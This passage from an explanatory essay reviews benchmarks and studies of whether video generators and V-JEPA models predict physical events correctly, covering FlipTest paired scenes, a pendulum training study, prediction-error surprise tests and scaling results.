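*Apple-π* (2026) tests prediction by giving a generator a picture labelled with masses, speeds and angles, then comparing the resulting motion with what the laws of mechanics require. The best video generator, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, scored 0.315 out of 1 on prediction, and Veo 3.1 scored 0.160.

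Seedance's overall score was higher, at 0.473, but that score also covers other skills. One part requires the generator to fade the scene to white and write the correct formula. Wan2.2 scored 0.009 on that part, which is little evidence of whether it can predict a fall. OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which combines image understanding with image generation, did better than every video generator, scoring 0.704 overall and 0.406 for motion, though it drew only a few key moments rather than a continuous video.

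*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond mechanics, testing video generators on 40 tasks that include melting, magnetism and surface tension. Its program measures ratios within a video, so it needs no real recording for comparison. For example, it checks that two pendulums of equal length and different weight take the same time to swing. Seedance 2.5 scored highest of the eight generators, with 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax-H3 with 54.89. Computer animations that obeyed the laws scored 97.53 for physics, so the measurements work well, at least on simple pictures.

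Scores varied widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. All eight generators scored above 93 on water settling at the same level in connected containers. None got any points for physics when a floating block of ice with a stone inside it melted in water. The water level should drop, because the stone displaces its own weight in water while the ice holds it up, but only its own volume once it sinks. This is a classic puzzle because people get it wrong too. None of these benchmarks includes people's predictions on the same tasks, so the scores don't show how far generators are from human level.

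### Looking right and being right

Free fall is the clearest example of how a video can look realistic but be physically inaccurate. The distance a dropped ball falls grows with the square of the time, so after two seconds it has fallen four times as far as after one. If a generated ball has fallen only twice as far, it is moving at a steady speed instead of accelerating, though it can still look round, shiny and correctly lit in every frame.

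In Gao and colleagues' free-fall test, every video passed a check for visual consistency, meaning the ball stayed recognisable and moved smoothly. The videos still averaged only 26.61 points out of 100. Passing the check gives a video 12 to 15 points, and physics accounts for up to 85, so on average the videos received only about 14% to 17% of the available physics points.

This is unsurprising given how generators learn. A ball that accelerates wrongly is only slightly out of place, which affects few pixels, and each frame looks normal on its own. Some falls in internet video are also cut short or switch to slow motion halfway down, so the distance fallen on screen doesn't grow with the square of time. Viewers' ratings don't provide much correction either. When Gao and colleagues had people rate the physics of videos on the same task, two people agreed only 57% of the time on which of two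 videos was better, or that they were equal.

### What accuracy costs

Much larger generators might still get the physics right. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly accuracy improves with scale on a task where every answer is either right or wrong. Each video starts with a solved 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, and the generator must show a given list of nine turns. The camera sees only three faces, so stickers go out of view and reappear elsewhere.

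The researchers trained models with 20 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 8 million videos. They measured computation in petaflop-days, each equal to a million billion operations a second for a day. With 3.14 petaflop-days, the largest model showed all twelve visible stickers correctly after 83.7% of turns.

The model can't have done this by memorising sequences, because the test sequences weren't in its training videos. With 18 possible first turns and 15 possibilities for each of the eight later turns, there are 18 × 15^8, or about 46 billion, possible sequences, and the training videos cover less than 0.02% of them. The model must have learned something about what each turn does and applied it in new orders. So a generator can do more than copy whole examples, although every individual turn was familiar, as the objects were in Kang and colleagues' new combinations.

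However, the training required a lot of computation. One mid-sized model drew a convincing cube early in training, but needed about 17 times as much computation to get the stickers right in the example the researchers followed. For a model of fixed size, more data soon made little difference. Going from 5 million to 8 million videos raised a 120-million-parameter model's accuracy from 48.1% to 49.3%. Larger models kept improving, but Guo and colleagues' projections of what 98% accuracy would require vary so widely that the researchers treat them only as illustrations.

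Prediction error during training was also a poor guide to accuracy. After training on 1.5 million videos, the billion-parameter model had a lower error than one with 70 million parameters but got 3.7% of the frames right, compared with 41% for the smaller model. A falling training error is therefore weak evidence that a generator is learning the state of the world, even when it falls smoothly.

The results without pixels support LeCun's view more. Guo and colleagues trained small networks, with about 2.8 million parameters, to predict the sticker colours directly as a list. One of them was right 99.9% of the time after twenty turns, and its training took about 0.0004 petaflop-days. When a 20-million-parameter video generator also had to predict the colours, and used its predictions to guide the picture, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 67.3%. A generator trained on video alone needed about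 30 times as much computation to match that.

This is good evidence that learning a compact state through pixels is wasteful. It isn't quite evidence for JEPA, because people chose the list of colours by hand. A JEPA would have to discover an equally useful representation on its own, and nobody knows what the list should contain for a kitchen.

Increasing the size of ordinary generators improves their physics unevenly. In *PhyGround*, Nvidia's Cosmos model scored 2.81 for solid objects with 14 billion parameters and 2.53 with 2 billion, but its scores for light were almost the same, at 3.38 and 3.35. Wan2.2 improved more on solid objects, from 2.58 with 5 billion parameters to 3.23 with 27 billion. On FlipTest, which compares closely matched scenes, larger models do little better than smaller ones.

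### Chains of collisions

Some physical predictions may need step-by-step computation, which more parameters don't automatically provide. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) trained generators on videos of balls bouncing in a box without friction. A formula can directly give a single ball's position at any moment, but with five balls each collision affects the next, so a simulator has to work through the collisions in order.

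The researchers compared generators that produce all the frames together with generators that produce a few at a time. To check each stretch of motion, they started a simulator from the balls' positions and speeds five frames earlier in the generated video, then measured the difference between the simulation and the video.

With five balls, the all-at-once generators got worse as the videos got longer, with balls passing through each other, merging or swapping colours. The generators that generated the video in order stayed almost equally accurate at every length. With one ball, both kinds did equally well, so length alone didn't explain the decline.

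Extra denoising passes brought no consistent benefit beyond about 50, though one might expect repeated passes to help a diffusion model work through the collisions. The ball at the fork helps explain why. The best guess there started in the middle only because the ball had two possible futures. If the ball can only go to +1, the best guess is +1 from the beginning, even in pure noise. Frictionless balls have only one possible future, so an ideal network would have to produce the finished video on its first pass, and later passes would only solve the same problem again.

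Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can only use what earlier layers have worked out, which limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. Diaz Chao and colleagues prove that if a network of fixed depth could make perfect guesses for videos of any length, then a fixed number of parallel steps would be enough to predict the balls' motion. Computer scientists widely believe that problems of this type can't be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps, but nobody has proved it.

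The proof assumes perfect guesses and a future with no randomness, though the researchers saw the same pattern in a version with a vibrating wall. It also concerns chains of unlimited length, so it doesn't show how many collisions a particular generator can handle. In the experiments, going from 10 layers to 30 helped more than widening the layers, as the argument predicts, but adding layers beyond 30 brought smaller gains.

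A larger generator of the same depth could therefore keep failing on long chains of collisions. The obvious remedy is to generate video in order, but LeCun objects to this because errors accumulate. The experiment doesn't settle that dispute, because its main measure restarts from the generated positions and so doesn't count earlier errors. LeCun's own design, JEPA, faces the same difficulty if it predicts a whole future in one pass, because it also has a fixed number of layers. It too would have to go step by step to follow a long chain.

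### What instructions and further training add

Video generators sometimes fail to show events that they are capable of showing. For *Dreaming in Distribution* (2026), Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues collected 1,487 clips of real accidents, such as a child tripping while running along a pavement. They marked the moment each accident became unavoidable and gave generators only the footage up to that point.

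On their own, the generators tended to return the scene to normal, so the child might keep running. Their videos came closer to what really happened when the researchers added a written forecast of the accident, which a language model with vision tools had produced from the same opening footage. So the footage contained cues that another kind of generative model could use. The video generators seem to have defaulted to the usual continuation, much as Kang and colleagues' models defaulted to the nearest training example.

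Another approach is to train an existing generator further. Wan2.2 has a variant called VBVR-Wan2.2, which its developers trained on video reasoning tasks. *Apple-π* tested both:

| Part of *Apple-π* | Wan2.2 | VBVR-Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the labels | 0.645 | 0.923 |
| Picking out the objects | 0.257 | 0.502 |
| Writing the right formula | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Drawing the scene at a later moment | 0.275 | 0.239 |
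| Generating the motion | 0.149 | 0.201 |

The extra training mostly improved how the model interprets a scene. The motion it generated improved slightly but remained poor. In Gao and colleagues' 40 tasks, the model with extra training beat the original on 18, did worse on 16 and tied on 6. Its score for reflected light rose from 0 to 95.75, while its score for a bouncing ball that loses height fell from 85.66 to 0. A model that had learned general laws would be unlikely to improve this much on one task while getting this much worse on another.

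Training a generator on physics itself is a more direct test. *PISA Experiments* (2025) took a generator that was bad at showing dropped objects and trained it further on a fairly small number of simulated drops. Its falls became much more accurate, and a second round of training that rewarded correct motion improved them again. But the improvement weakened in conditions unlike the simulated ones. When a picture left the height of the drop uncertain, the generator also failed to reproduce the right spread of outcomes. Further training can evidently teach a generator how a particular kind of fall looks, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would need to predict falls that nobody thought to simulate.

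## Does the predicted future change when the scene changes?

A generator that always shows a box falling off a table will be right whenever the box falls, so scoring one video at a time can't distinguish it from a generator that accounts for how far the box sticks out over the edge. To tell them apart, researchers make a small change to the opening picture that reverses what should happen next, and check whether the generated video changes too.

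Two studies from November 2026 that changed the scene in this way seem to disagree. In one, video generators almost never responded to the detail that decides the outcome. In the other, generators learned the motion of a swinging lamp well enough to reproduce an effect most people never notice.

### Pairs with opposite futures

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, built a benchmark called FlipTest from 1,680 opening pictures of simulated and real-world scenes. In one simulated task, a cube with 20-centimetre sides rests near the edge of a desk. It stays put if its centre of mass is over the desk and tips off if the centre is past the edge. Each pair of pictures has the same camera position and objects, but the centre of mass is 8 to 45 millimetres inside the edge in one picture and the same distance past it in the other. In other tasks, a ball is slightly too wide or slightly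 too narrow for a pipe, or a seesaw has a little more turning force on one side.

The generator receives one picture and a prompt that names both possible outcomes. The prompt for the box also states that the outcome depends on the overhang. The first level of FlipTest has 300 pairs, and a generator solves a pair only if both videos show the correct outcome.

Random guessing solves ½ × ½ = 25% of the pairs. A generator that gives the same answer every time scores 0%, because it always gets one picture right and the other wrong. More generally, if a generator ignores the picture and shows a fall with probability *p*, it solves a pair with probability

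*p*(1 − *p*).

This peaks at 25% when *p* is ½ and drops to 9% when *p* is 0.9. A score below 25% therefore usually means that the generator strongly favours one outcome, not that it has the physics backwards. Researchers had already used paired scoring on vision-language models that answer questions about existing videos. According to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), the best model of the time scored 40.2% on one such benchmark and people scored 92.9%.

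A generator could also solve pairs by changing its video whenever anything in the picture moves, so the second level checks for this. It uses four evenly spaced positions, for example with the centre of the box 6 centimetres inside the edge, 2 inside, 2 past and 6 past. Each step moves the box by 4 centimetres, but only the middle step should change the outcome. Luo and colleagues define selective sensitivity as the share of middle steps where the outcome changes minus the share of outer steps where it does. It averages zero for a generator that never changes its answer and for one that changes it at random.

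The third level tests 30 positions per scene, most of them close to the tipping point. With a perfect predictor, the share of videos showing a fall would jump from 0 to 1 at the tipping point.

### Eleven generators, one future

The best of the 11 generators, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3% of the pairs in real scenes and 5.3% in simulated ones, an average of 18.3%. No generator solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs, and none solved any pair with the box on the desk. When both videos in a simulated pair were clear, they showed the same outcome 89% of the time.

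On the second level, selective sensitivity ranged from −0.07 to +0.07, and no generator's score was distinguishable from zero. On the third level, moving past the tipping point raised the share of videos showing the event by at most 6 percentage points.

The results on real scenes are slightly more favourable to the generators than the headline score. In Luo and colleagues' breakdown, the generators produced both correct outcomes in 307 real pairs, and clearly changed their answer but got it wrong in 55. If the changes had been random, the two numbers would have been similar, so the generators must have used something in the pictures. In simulation the numbers were 60 and 42, which is close to chance. Many real pairs differ in something easy to recognise, such as whether a hand is holding a small cup above a large one or a large cup above a small one. The generators solved 53% of those cup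 pairs on average, but under 5% of the pairs with an object at the edge of a table. The tests of selective sensitivity use only simulated scenes, so they don't show how selective the generators are when the clue is this familiar.

The researchers then put the correct outcome in the prompt. Gemini Omni Flash's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, so it can usually draw the right event once it no longer has to work out which one will happen. (This experiment used one judge instead of two, which makes scoring slightly more lenient, but on real pairs that difference is worth only about 3 points.)

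Describing the outcome to a generator helps less when one event has to cause another. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, tested nine generators on scenes such as domino runs. Describing the whole chain of events raised the average score for showing the right events from 0.193 to 0.325 out of 1. The score for showing movement in the right place at the right time rose only from 0.043 to 0.067. When the researchers deleted, moved or resized a single object, or changed its mass, the generators often failed to show the consequences, and changed movements that should have stayed the same.

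### A language model and the same pictures

FlipTest's most informative comparison is with Gemini 4 Argon, a vision-language model that received the same pictures but answered in text instead of drawing. It solved 87.3% of the real pairs, compared with 31.3% for the best generator. It did less well on the third level, where it judged 74.2% of the pictures correctly. In the pictures closest to the tipping point, it was right only 38% of the time because its mistakes tended to be in the same direction. For example, it predicted that 42 blocks resting safely on a slope would slide.

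Luo and colleagues then let the same model write and run Python programs to measure the picture before answering. It solved 93.3% of the real pairs and 477 of the 480 third-level pictures. Letting it rebuild the scene in a physics simulator added almost nothing. Running the simulation changed only 4 of 761 answers, so the model could apply the physics once it had measured the scene.

This agrees with the earlier evidence that vision-language models have more trouble with perception than with reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon avoids that weakness by having a program do the measuring, but a typical run took about ten minutes, much longer than a real box takes to fall.

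The comparison partly supports and partly weakens LeCun's case. It counts against generating pixels, at least as developers currently train these systems, because the pictures contained the deciding information and the generators didn't use it. But the system that succeeded is an autoregressive language model, the kind LeCun tells students not to work on. To use FlipTest as evidence against generative models in general, he would have to explain why one of them did so well.

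However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training goal, because Gemini 4 Argon and the video generators also differ in size, training data and design. Their tasks differed too, since the language model had to predict what would happen and the generators had to continue a video. Developers train the generators to make attractive videos that follow instructions. A generator might hold information about the overhang in its network and still produce the more familiar scene.

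### How far to trust the scores

Luo and colleagues generated only one video per picture. When a generator is uncertain, it should produce a fall in some videos and not in others, so a single video can't show which outcome it produces more often. But this doesn't explain the low scores. A generator that showed the right outcome just 60% of the time for each picture would get both pictures right in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the pairs, about twice the best score.

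Two Gemini models judged the videos, and a video passed only if both rated its outcome correct. One judge matched the researchers' own labels on 79% of 600 videos. At that error rate, a perfect generator would score only about 62%, because both videos in a pair have to pass. Clear videos are probably easier to judge, since Gemini Omni Flash scored 86.7% on real scenes when it was given the outcome. Even 62% is more than three times the best score when the outcome wasn't given.

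Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which also makes the judges, the best generator and the language model in the comparison, so it helps that a separate benchmark with other judges found similar failures. *GeoFlip Preview* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 482 pairs of scenes, such as a chair with its legs far enough apart to stand and one with its legs too close together. The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with Anthropic's Opus as a check. The best of 16 generators, Wan2.2, scored 28%.

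That score isn't directly comparable with FlipTest's because GeoFlip averages the accuracy for each outcome and doesn't require both videos in a pair to be right. In a task with two outcomes, a generator that always showed the same one would therefore score 50%. The generators scored lower because many videos showed neither outcome clearly enough to count. In some, solid objects bent or new ones appeared. The judges could recognise events that were shown properly, since Opus identified 94% of the events in the simulator's own videos.

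Only 59 of the 300 pictures in FlipTest's "real" scenes come from footage of an event that the researchers filmed. The other 241 are edited photographs or staged synthetic images, for which the correct outcome depends on how the researchers built the pair. The researchers report no score for people on the same pictures, and people would probably also misjudge some boxes that are only 8 millimetres from tipping. They also didn't test a JEPA, so FlipTest can't show whether LeCun's alternative would do better.

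### A lamp in an earthquake

The second study asks whether training on video can teach a generator a physical law at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, simulated lamps hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The generator receives a picture of the lamp and a record of how the ceiling moves, and has to produce 12 seconds of the lamp's motion. The lamp obeys the equation

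θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(*u*″/*L*) cos θ.

Here θ is the lamp's angle from vertical, θ′ is how fast that angle changes, and θ″ is the angular acceleration. The ζ term represents the slight friction that makes the swing die down, and ω² sin θ represents gravity pulling the lamp back to the middle. On the right, *u*″ is the ceiling's sideways acceleration. *L* is the lamp's effective length, which sets the frequency of its swing through ω² = *g*/*L*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity.

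Li, Wang and colleagues tested three consequences of this equation and the rigid rod, each needing a more complete grasp of the system.

- **Resonance.** The lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's own rhythm. It follows a slowly moving ceiling and hardly responds to a rapidly shaking one.
- **The arc.** A rigid rod keeps the lamp on a circle, so moving sideways also lifts it. A point that hangs a distance *D* below the ceiling and moves sideways by *x* rises by *D* − √(*D*² − *x*²). If *D* is 1 metre, moving 10 centimetres sideways raises it by only 5 millimetres, and moving 50 centimetres raises it by 13 centimetres.
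- **A longer period for wider swings.** Gravity's pull back to the middle grows more slowly than the angle, so a swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1% longer than one of 10 degrees.

The researchers took six existing generators, froze their original parameters and trained a small number of new parameters on 5,206 simulated videos. They used the ordinary flow-matching loss, which has no term for gravity, the rod or anything else from the equation. The videos contain little evidence of the third effect, which accounts for only 0.74% as much squared displacement as the swing.

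| Generator after training | Resonance | Arc | Longer period, after seeing 2 seconds of motion | Longer period, from one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 3 of 4 runs |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5, Helios, Cosmos3-Nano, Kandinsky | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | Yes | No | No | No |

Five of the six generators therefore reproduced all three effects when given two seconds of the lamp moving. To check whether the generators were copying the period from that motion, the researchers replaced it with a false swing whose period didn't depend on its width. The generators mostly returned to the correct behaviour, and the remaining influence of the false swing faded within six seconds.

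Wan2.2 also handled lamps shorter and longer than any in its training videos. Its typical error in effective length was at most 6.3%. The nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away, so copying the nearest example, as Kang and colleagues' generators did, would have produced a larger error. From a photograph of a real lamp, Wan2.2 generated a swing whose timing matched the equation.

But as released, before the extra training, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases, and most couldn't even preserve the lamp's shape. The study shows what the training method can teach with suitable examples, but not that the generators had already learned the law of the pendulum from internet video.

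The earlier training still made a difference. Two models trained from scratch on the 5,206 lamp videos fitted normal cases more closely than Wan2.2 did. But they couldn't keep the lamp's shape when it started at a steep angle, and they merged the lamps into one when a picture showed three. The pretrained generators kept all three. They had apparently learned something general about objects from large-scale video training that they couldn't have learned from videos of a single lamp.

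The set-up also avoided the problem that worries LeCun most, because the lamp hangs in front of a plain black background with no leaves or ripples to predict. The training score gave the lamp a weight of 0.7 and its surroundings 0.3. So the study is good evidence against the claim that generators can't learn a physical law by predicting video, but it is little help in estimating how much training they would need to learn the same law in a cluttered room.

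### Reading the state and knowing the law

The two studies are compatible because one tests generators as released and the other tests what further training can add. Both studies included Wan2.2. As released, it solved 14% of FlipTest's pairs, and after training on lamps it was the most accurate of the six generators.

Predicting a physical event requires at least three abilities. A model has to infer the current state from its input, such as where the lamp is and how fast it is moving. It has to have learned the law that turns this state into the next one. And it has to keep track of the state as it predicts each later step. A failure in any of the three could produce a wrong video.

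Both studies find a serious weakness in reading the state from a single picture. In FlipTest, measuring the picture was enough for a language model to get nearly everything right. In the lamp study, when HunyuanVideo-1.5 was given only a picture of the lamp at 60 degrees, it always left the lamp hanging motionless in mid-air. After seeing two seconds of real motion that ended in the same position, it made the lamp swing with roughly the right period, so it had learned the law but didn't apply it to the picture alone.

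The two failures differ in how much the opening picture shows. A picture of a box on a desk contains everything needed to predict whether it will fall, but a picture of a tilted lamp doesn't show whether the lamp is moving, so the generator has to treat it as starting at rest. All the lamps in the training videos started near the vertical, so a still lamp at 60 degrees was unfamiliar as well as ambiguous. Showing the generators a longer opening clip fixed most of the trouble with the lamp, but it is unlikely to help with the box, which doesn't move until it starts to tip.

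### How errors pass from one window to the next

The lamp study also measured how well generators carry the state forward. The generators made each 12-second video in six two-second windows, and after the first window they worked from the last two seconds of their own output. When the researchers gave them the true preceding two seconds instead, the sideways error fell by between 61% and 76%, so most of the error in each window came from earlier windows.

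A pendulum with little friction is a hard test because friction shrinks an error in the swing by only 2% to 4% over two seconds. If each window adds a new error of 1 millimetre and 3% of the old error fades, the total after six windows is 5.6 millimetres, compared with 6 if nothing faded. The measured errors also grew almost steadily.

*Clean Forcing* (2026) attributes this kind of drift to a mismatch between training and use. In training, a generator continues real footage, but in use it has to continue its own imperfect video. According to the paper, the cumulative error can grow with the square of the number of windows, as in Ross and Bagnell's analysis of imitation. For example, if the error is 1 in the first window, 2 in the second and so on, the total over six windows is 21, compared with 6 if the error stayed at 1. The lamp results fit this pattern.

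To find out what gets lost between windows, Li, Wang and colleagues altered the two seconds of footage that the generators worked from. Replacing it with a still image of the last frame made errors about ten times larger, so the generators were using the lamp's motion as well as its position. When the true footage was delayed by two frames, a twelfth of a second, five of the six generators did worse than when they worked from their own output. Redrawing a generator's own version of the swing in clean images barely helped, because the main problem was that the lamp was in the wrong place at the wrong time.

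Correct footage doesn't fix every error either. In another experiment, a version of Wan2.2 learned to show a block rocking on the floor. A real block loses speed each time it strikes the floor, but the generated block lost at most 31% as much as it should have. Even when the model was given the true preceding footage, the block lost less than half as much speed as it should have. Training may teach impacts less well than gravity because an impact is over in an instant, while gravity acts throughout a swing.

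### Asking for the Moon's gravity

A generator might interpret a scene correctly but still not adjust its prediction correctly when the physical conditions change. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*PhysResponse*, 2026) gave ten generators each scene's gravity, friction and starting speed, then estimated the values that best fitted the generated motion.

The gravity estimate came from running a simulator of the same scene with many values of gravity and choosing the one that best matched the generated video. The other conditions had to stay fixed because different causes can produce the same motion. A sliding object slows down at a rate of *μg*, where *μ* measures friction and *g* is gravity, so *μ* = 0.2 with *g* = 10 looks exactly like *μ* = 0.4 with *g* = 5.

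The prompts had almost no effect on gravity in the generated videos. When MiniMax-H3 was prompted with the Moon's gravity of 1.62 metres per second squared, objects in its video fell as if gravity were about 11.8, which is stronger than on Earth. At that rate, an object dropped from 1 metre would land after 0.4 seconds instead of 1.1. Across the ten generators, the correlation between requested and estimated gravity ranged from −0.13 to +0.16. The same estimation method gave +0.77 for the simulator's own videos, so the method's limitations explain only part of the generators' low correlations.

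Most generators also failed when a change in conditions should have reversed the outcome. For example, a book pushed fast enough should tip a can onto a shelf, while a slower book should leave it on the table. With prompts that listed only the physical values, the generators got both outcomes right at most 12% of the time, excluding outcomes the automatic judge couldn't decide. Wan2.2 reached 42% with more detailed prompts, but those prompts described what was supposed to happen.

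Poor vision can't be the whole explanation here, because the generators received the numbers in words. Similarly, the generators in the lamp study received each lamp's length as a number as well as a picture, and they still followed the picture when the number was wrong. Numbers that should have changed the period of the swing in Wan2.2's videos by 17% typically changed it by only 0.3%. Following the picture worked well there because the picture was right. But it is a serious fault in a simulator that has to show what would happen if the floor were more slippery, since a slippery floor may look the same as a dry one.

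Further training helped again, but unevenly. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller version of Wan2.2 on simulated videos with varied conditions, then tested it on four kinds of interaction it hadn't seen. Its typical error in starting speed fell from 93% to 13–16%, depending on the version, and its error in gravity fell from 140% to 40–69%. Success on pairs with opposite outcomes improved less reliably. In the full set of scenes, it rose from 0% to 15% for one version but fell from 8% to 5% for another that used a different style of prompt. A generator can evidently learn more accurate motion without getting better at cases where a small difference changes the outcome.

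### A reversed outcome for V-JEPA 2

No study has tested a JEPA with FlipTest, but one experiment comes close. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. Each scene had two clips, one in which the ball stops at the height of the platform and one in which it keeps falling. Only the first is possible with the platform, and only the second with the opening.

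V-JEPA 2 received the first quarter of each clip and predicted representations of the rest. If its prediction error reflected what is physically possible, falling should have produced the larger error when the ball was above the platform, and stopping should have produced it when the ball was above the opening. Instead, stopping produced the larger error on average in both scenes.

The researchers also set a single error threshold for calling a clip impossible. It classified 53.9% of clips correctly, where guessing would give 50%, and wrongly rejected about 69% of the possible clips. This is a reason to be cautious about LeCun's claim that V-JEPA can flag impossible events, since a high error may only mean that a movement is hard to predict.

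The experiment covers one simulated event and doesn't test whether V-JEPA 2 can choose between outcomes, so its result can't be ranked against the generators' scores. V-JEPA 2's representations may also contain information about the platform that its prediction error doesn't reflect.

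## What video models represent internally

A video generator's output doesn't show everything its network has learned, and a JEPA produces no video. Researchers therefore test models without having them generate anything. They compare a model's prediction errors on possible and impossible events, or train a small classifier to read physical facts from its representations.

### Surprise as prediction error

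Psychologists test what infants expect by measuring how long they look at possible and impossible events, a method called violation of expectation. A longer look at the impossible event suggests that the infant expected something else. The two events have to match in every other respect, because an infant may also look longer at a brighter toy.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the method to V-JEPA. They used its prediction error as a measure of surprise:

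1. The program takes a window of 16 or 32 frames and gives V-JEPA's encoder only the first few.
2. The predictor forecasts the representation of the remaining frames.
3. The target encoder receives the whole window and computes the actual representation of those frames.
4. The program adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. If the forecast is (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and the actual representation is (0.2, 0.4, 0.3), the surprise is 0 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7.
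5. The window moves forward two frames and the process repeats. The clip's score is the average over all windows.

The clip with the higher score in each matched pair counts as the model's choice of the impossible one. V-JEPA needs no further training for this test, although it was trained to fill in hidden blocks of video, not specifically to forecast.

A violation changes the score only slightly. In clips about object permanence, where something might vanish behind a screen, the average score was about 0.56, and the violation raised it by about 0.008, or 1.4%. Scores for different physically possible clips typically varied by twice that amount, 0.016, because some scenes are harder to predict than others. A clip's average score is therefore poor evidence unless it is compared with the score of a matched clip. To judge clips one at a time, Garrido and colleagues got better results by using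 the highest surprise at any moment, which picks out the violation itself.

### V-JEPA against a pixel predictor and two chatbots

Garrido and colleagues tested video models on three benchmarks of matched clips. IntPhys and GRASP are simulated, and InfLevel is filmed. V-JEPA picked the impossible clip 98% of the time on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel; guessing would give 50% on each. It was the only model in the study that clearly beat untrained networks on all three.

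VideoMAEv2, which learns by predicting the pixels in hidden blocks of video, scored close to chance. So did two vision-language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were given both clips and had to name the impossible one. On a separate set of IntPhys clips, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online, and both did worse when the violation happened out of sight.

LeCun co-wrote the paper, and the result fits his view of the training goal. But V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 also learned from different videos, which could account for much of the gap. When Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA only on short clips of single actions, such as throwing something, it scored near chance on IntPhys. It scored much better when trained on tutorial videos, even a small sample of them, so the quantity of video doesn't explain the difference.

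VideoMAEv2 is also a poor stand-in for Sora or Veo. It makes a single prediction for each hidden block, so it has the averaging problem that diffusion models avoid by sampling. Its low score is evidence against one way of predicting pixels, and the comparison included no diffusion generator.

The researchers also chose how many frames each model received before its forecast. For each model and physical principle, they kept the number that gave the best score, to find the best performance the model could reach. This makes the scores somewhat higher than a user would get without knowing the answers. With one fixed setting for all tests, V-JEPA's scores fell a little but stayed above chance.

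V-JEPA's scores vary widely between physical principles. A version trained on tutorial videos scored 98% on GRASP's tests of support, such as whether an object stays up without a platform beneath it, and 75% on gravity. It did no better than untrained networks on collisions, constant colour and solidity (whether one object can pass through another). Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, or too quick for V-JEPA's low frame rate. They also suggest that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

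InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity rely on a separate introductory video that shows the objects involved. Without it, nobody could tell which clip is impossible. V-JEPA can't process that much video, so its 62% score partly reflects questions it lacked the information to answer.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting representations is enough for a model to acquire some intuitive physics, but they state that their results don't rule out language models or pixel predictors acquiring it too.

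### A harder test

The later benchmark IntPhys 2 has more realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay hidden for longer. Bordes and colleagues ran the same kind of surprise test on it and reported each model's score on the original IntPhys for comparison.

| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos (a video generator) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
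| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |

On IntPhys 2, all four models scored much closer to chance than to people's 96.4%. V-JEPA's 98% evidently depended on simple scenes. On the part of the benchmark whose answers Bordes and colleagues keep private, people scored 92.4% and V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4%.

In the column for the original test, Nvidia's Cosmos scored within two points of V-JEPA 2. Cosmos, which Garrido and colleagues' comparison did not include, is a real generator that learned to predict future video in a compressed code it can turn back into pictures. Training a model to reproduce the picture therefore doesn't rule out a high score on this kind of test, whatever the reason for VideoMAEv2's failure.

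Limited memory may explain part of V-JEPA's drop in performance on IntPhys 2. On the original test, V-JEPA processed 2.1 seconds of video at a time (16 frames at 7.5 frames a second). If an object stays hidden for longer than that, none of the frames in the window show it, so its failure to return can't raise the prediction error. Spreading the 16 frames over a ten-second clip would solve this, but at 1.6 frames a second the motion becomes too jerky to follow. The low scores therefore don't show how much physics V-JEPA has learned about objects that appear within its window.

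### Surprise in a diffusion model

Most diffusion generators don't forecast later frames from earlier ones, so researchers need another measure of surprise. In *LikePhys*, Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025) used the error on the generators' own training task, which is to predict the noise added to a clip. They added the same noise to a possible clip and its impossible partner, then compared the generator's errors at ten noise levels. A lower error roughly means that the generator assigns the clip a higher probability, so the generator fails a pair if the impossible clip gets the lower error.

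One study tested 12 generators on simulated scenes of colliding balls, cloth, water and shadows. The best, Tencent's Hunyuan, failed on an average of 43.6% of pairs, where guessing would fail on 50%. The worst failed on 60.8%. Failure rates also varied widely by scene. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 failed on only 13.3% of the pendulum pairs but on 64% of the river pairs.

Hunyuan failed on 77.1% of the pairs with a waving flag, which is much worse than guessing and means that its denoising error was usually lower for the impossible clip. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible motion can be simpler to predict. In some of their impossible clips, part of the flag freezes in place, and a frozen flag is easier to denoise than a fluttering one. The error therefore reflects both how plausible an event is and how hard it is to predict, as V-JEPA 2's error did with the falling ball.

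The measure still tracks, to some degree, how physically accurate people find a generator's videos. Yuan and colleagues ranked the generators by failure rate and by people's ratings of physical accuracy. The two rankings agreed on about 72% of pairs of generators (Kendall's tau = 0.44).

On the original IntPhys, Hunyuan was correct on 69.5% of pairs and the large Wan2.1 on 49.2%. Both scores are well below Cosmos's 85.4%, but Bordes and colleagues had Cosmos predict later frames, while Yuan and colleagues gave Hunyuan and Wan2.1 the whole clip with noise added. Because both the models and the measures differed, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each.

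### What a probe can and cannot show

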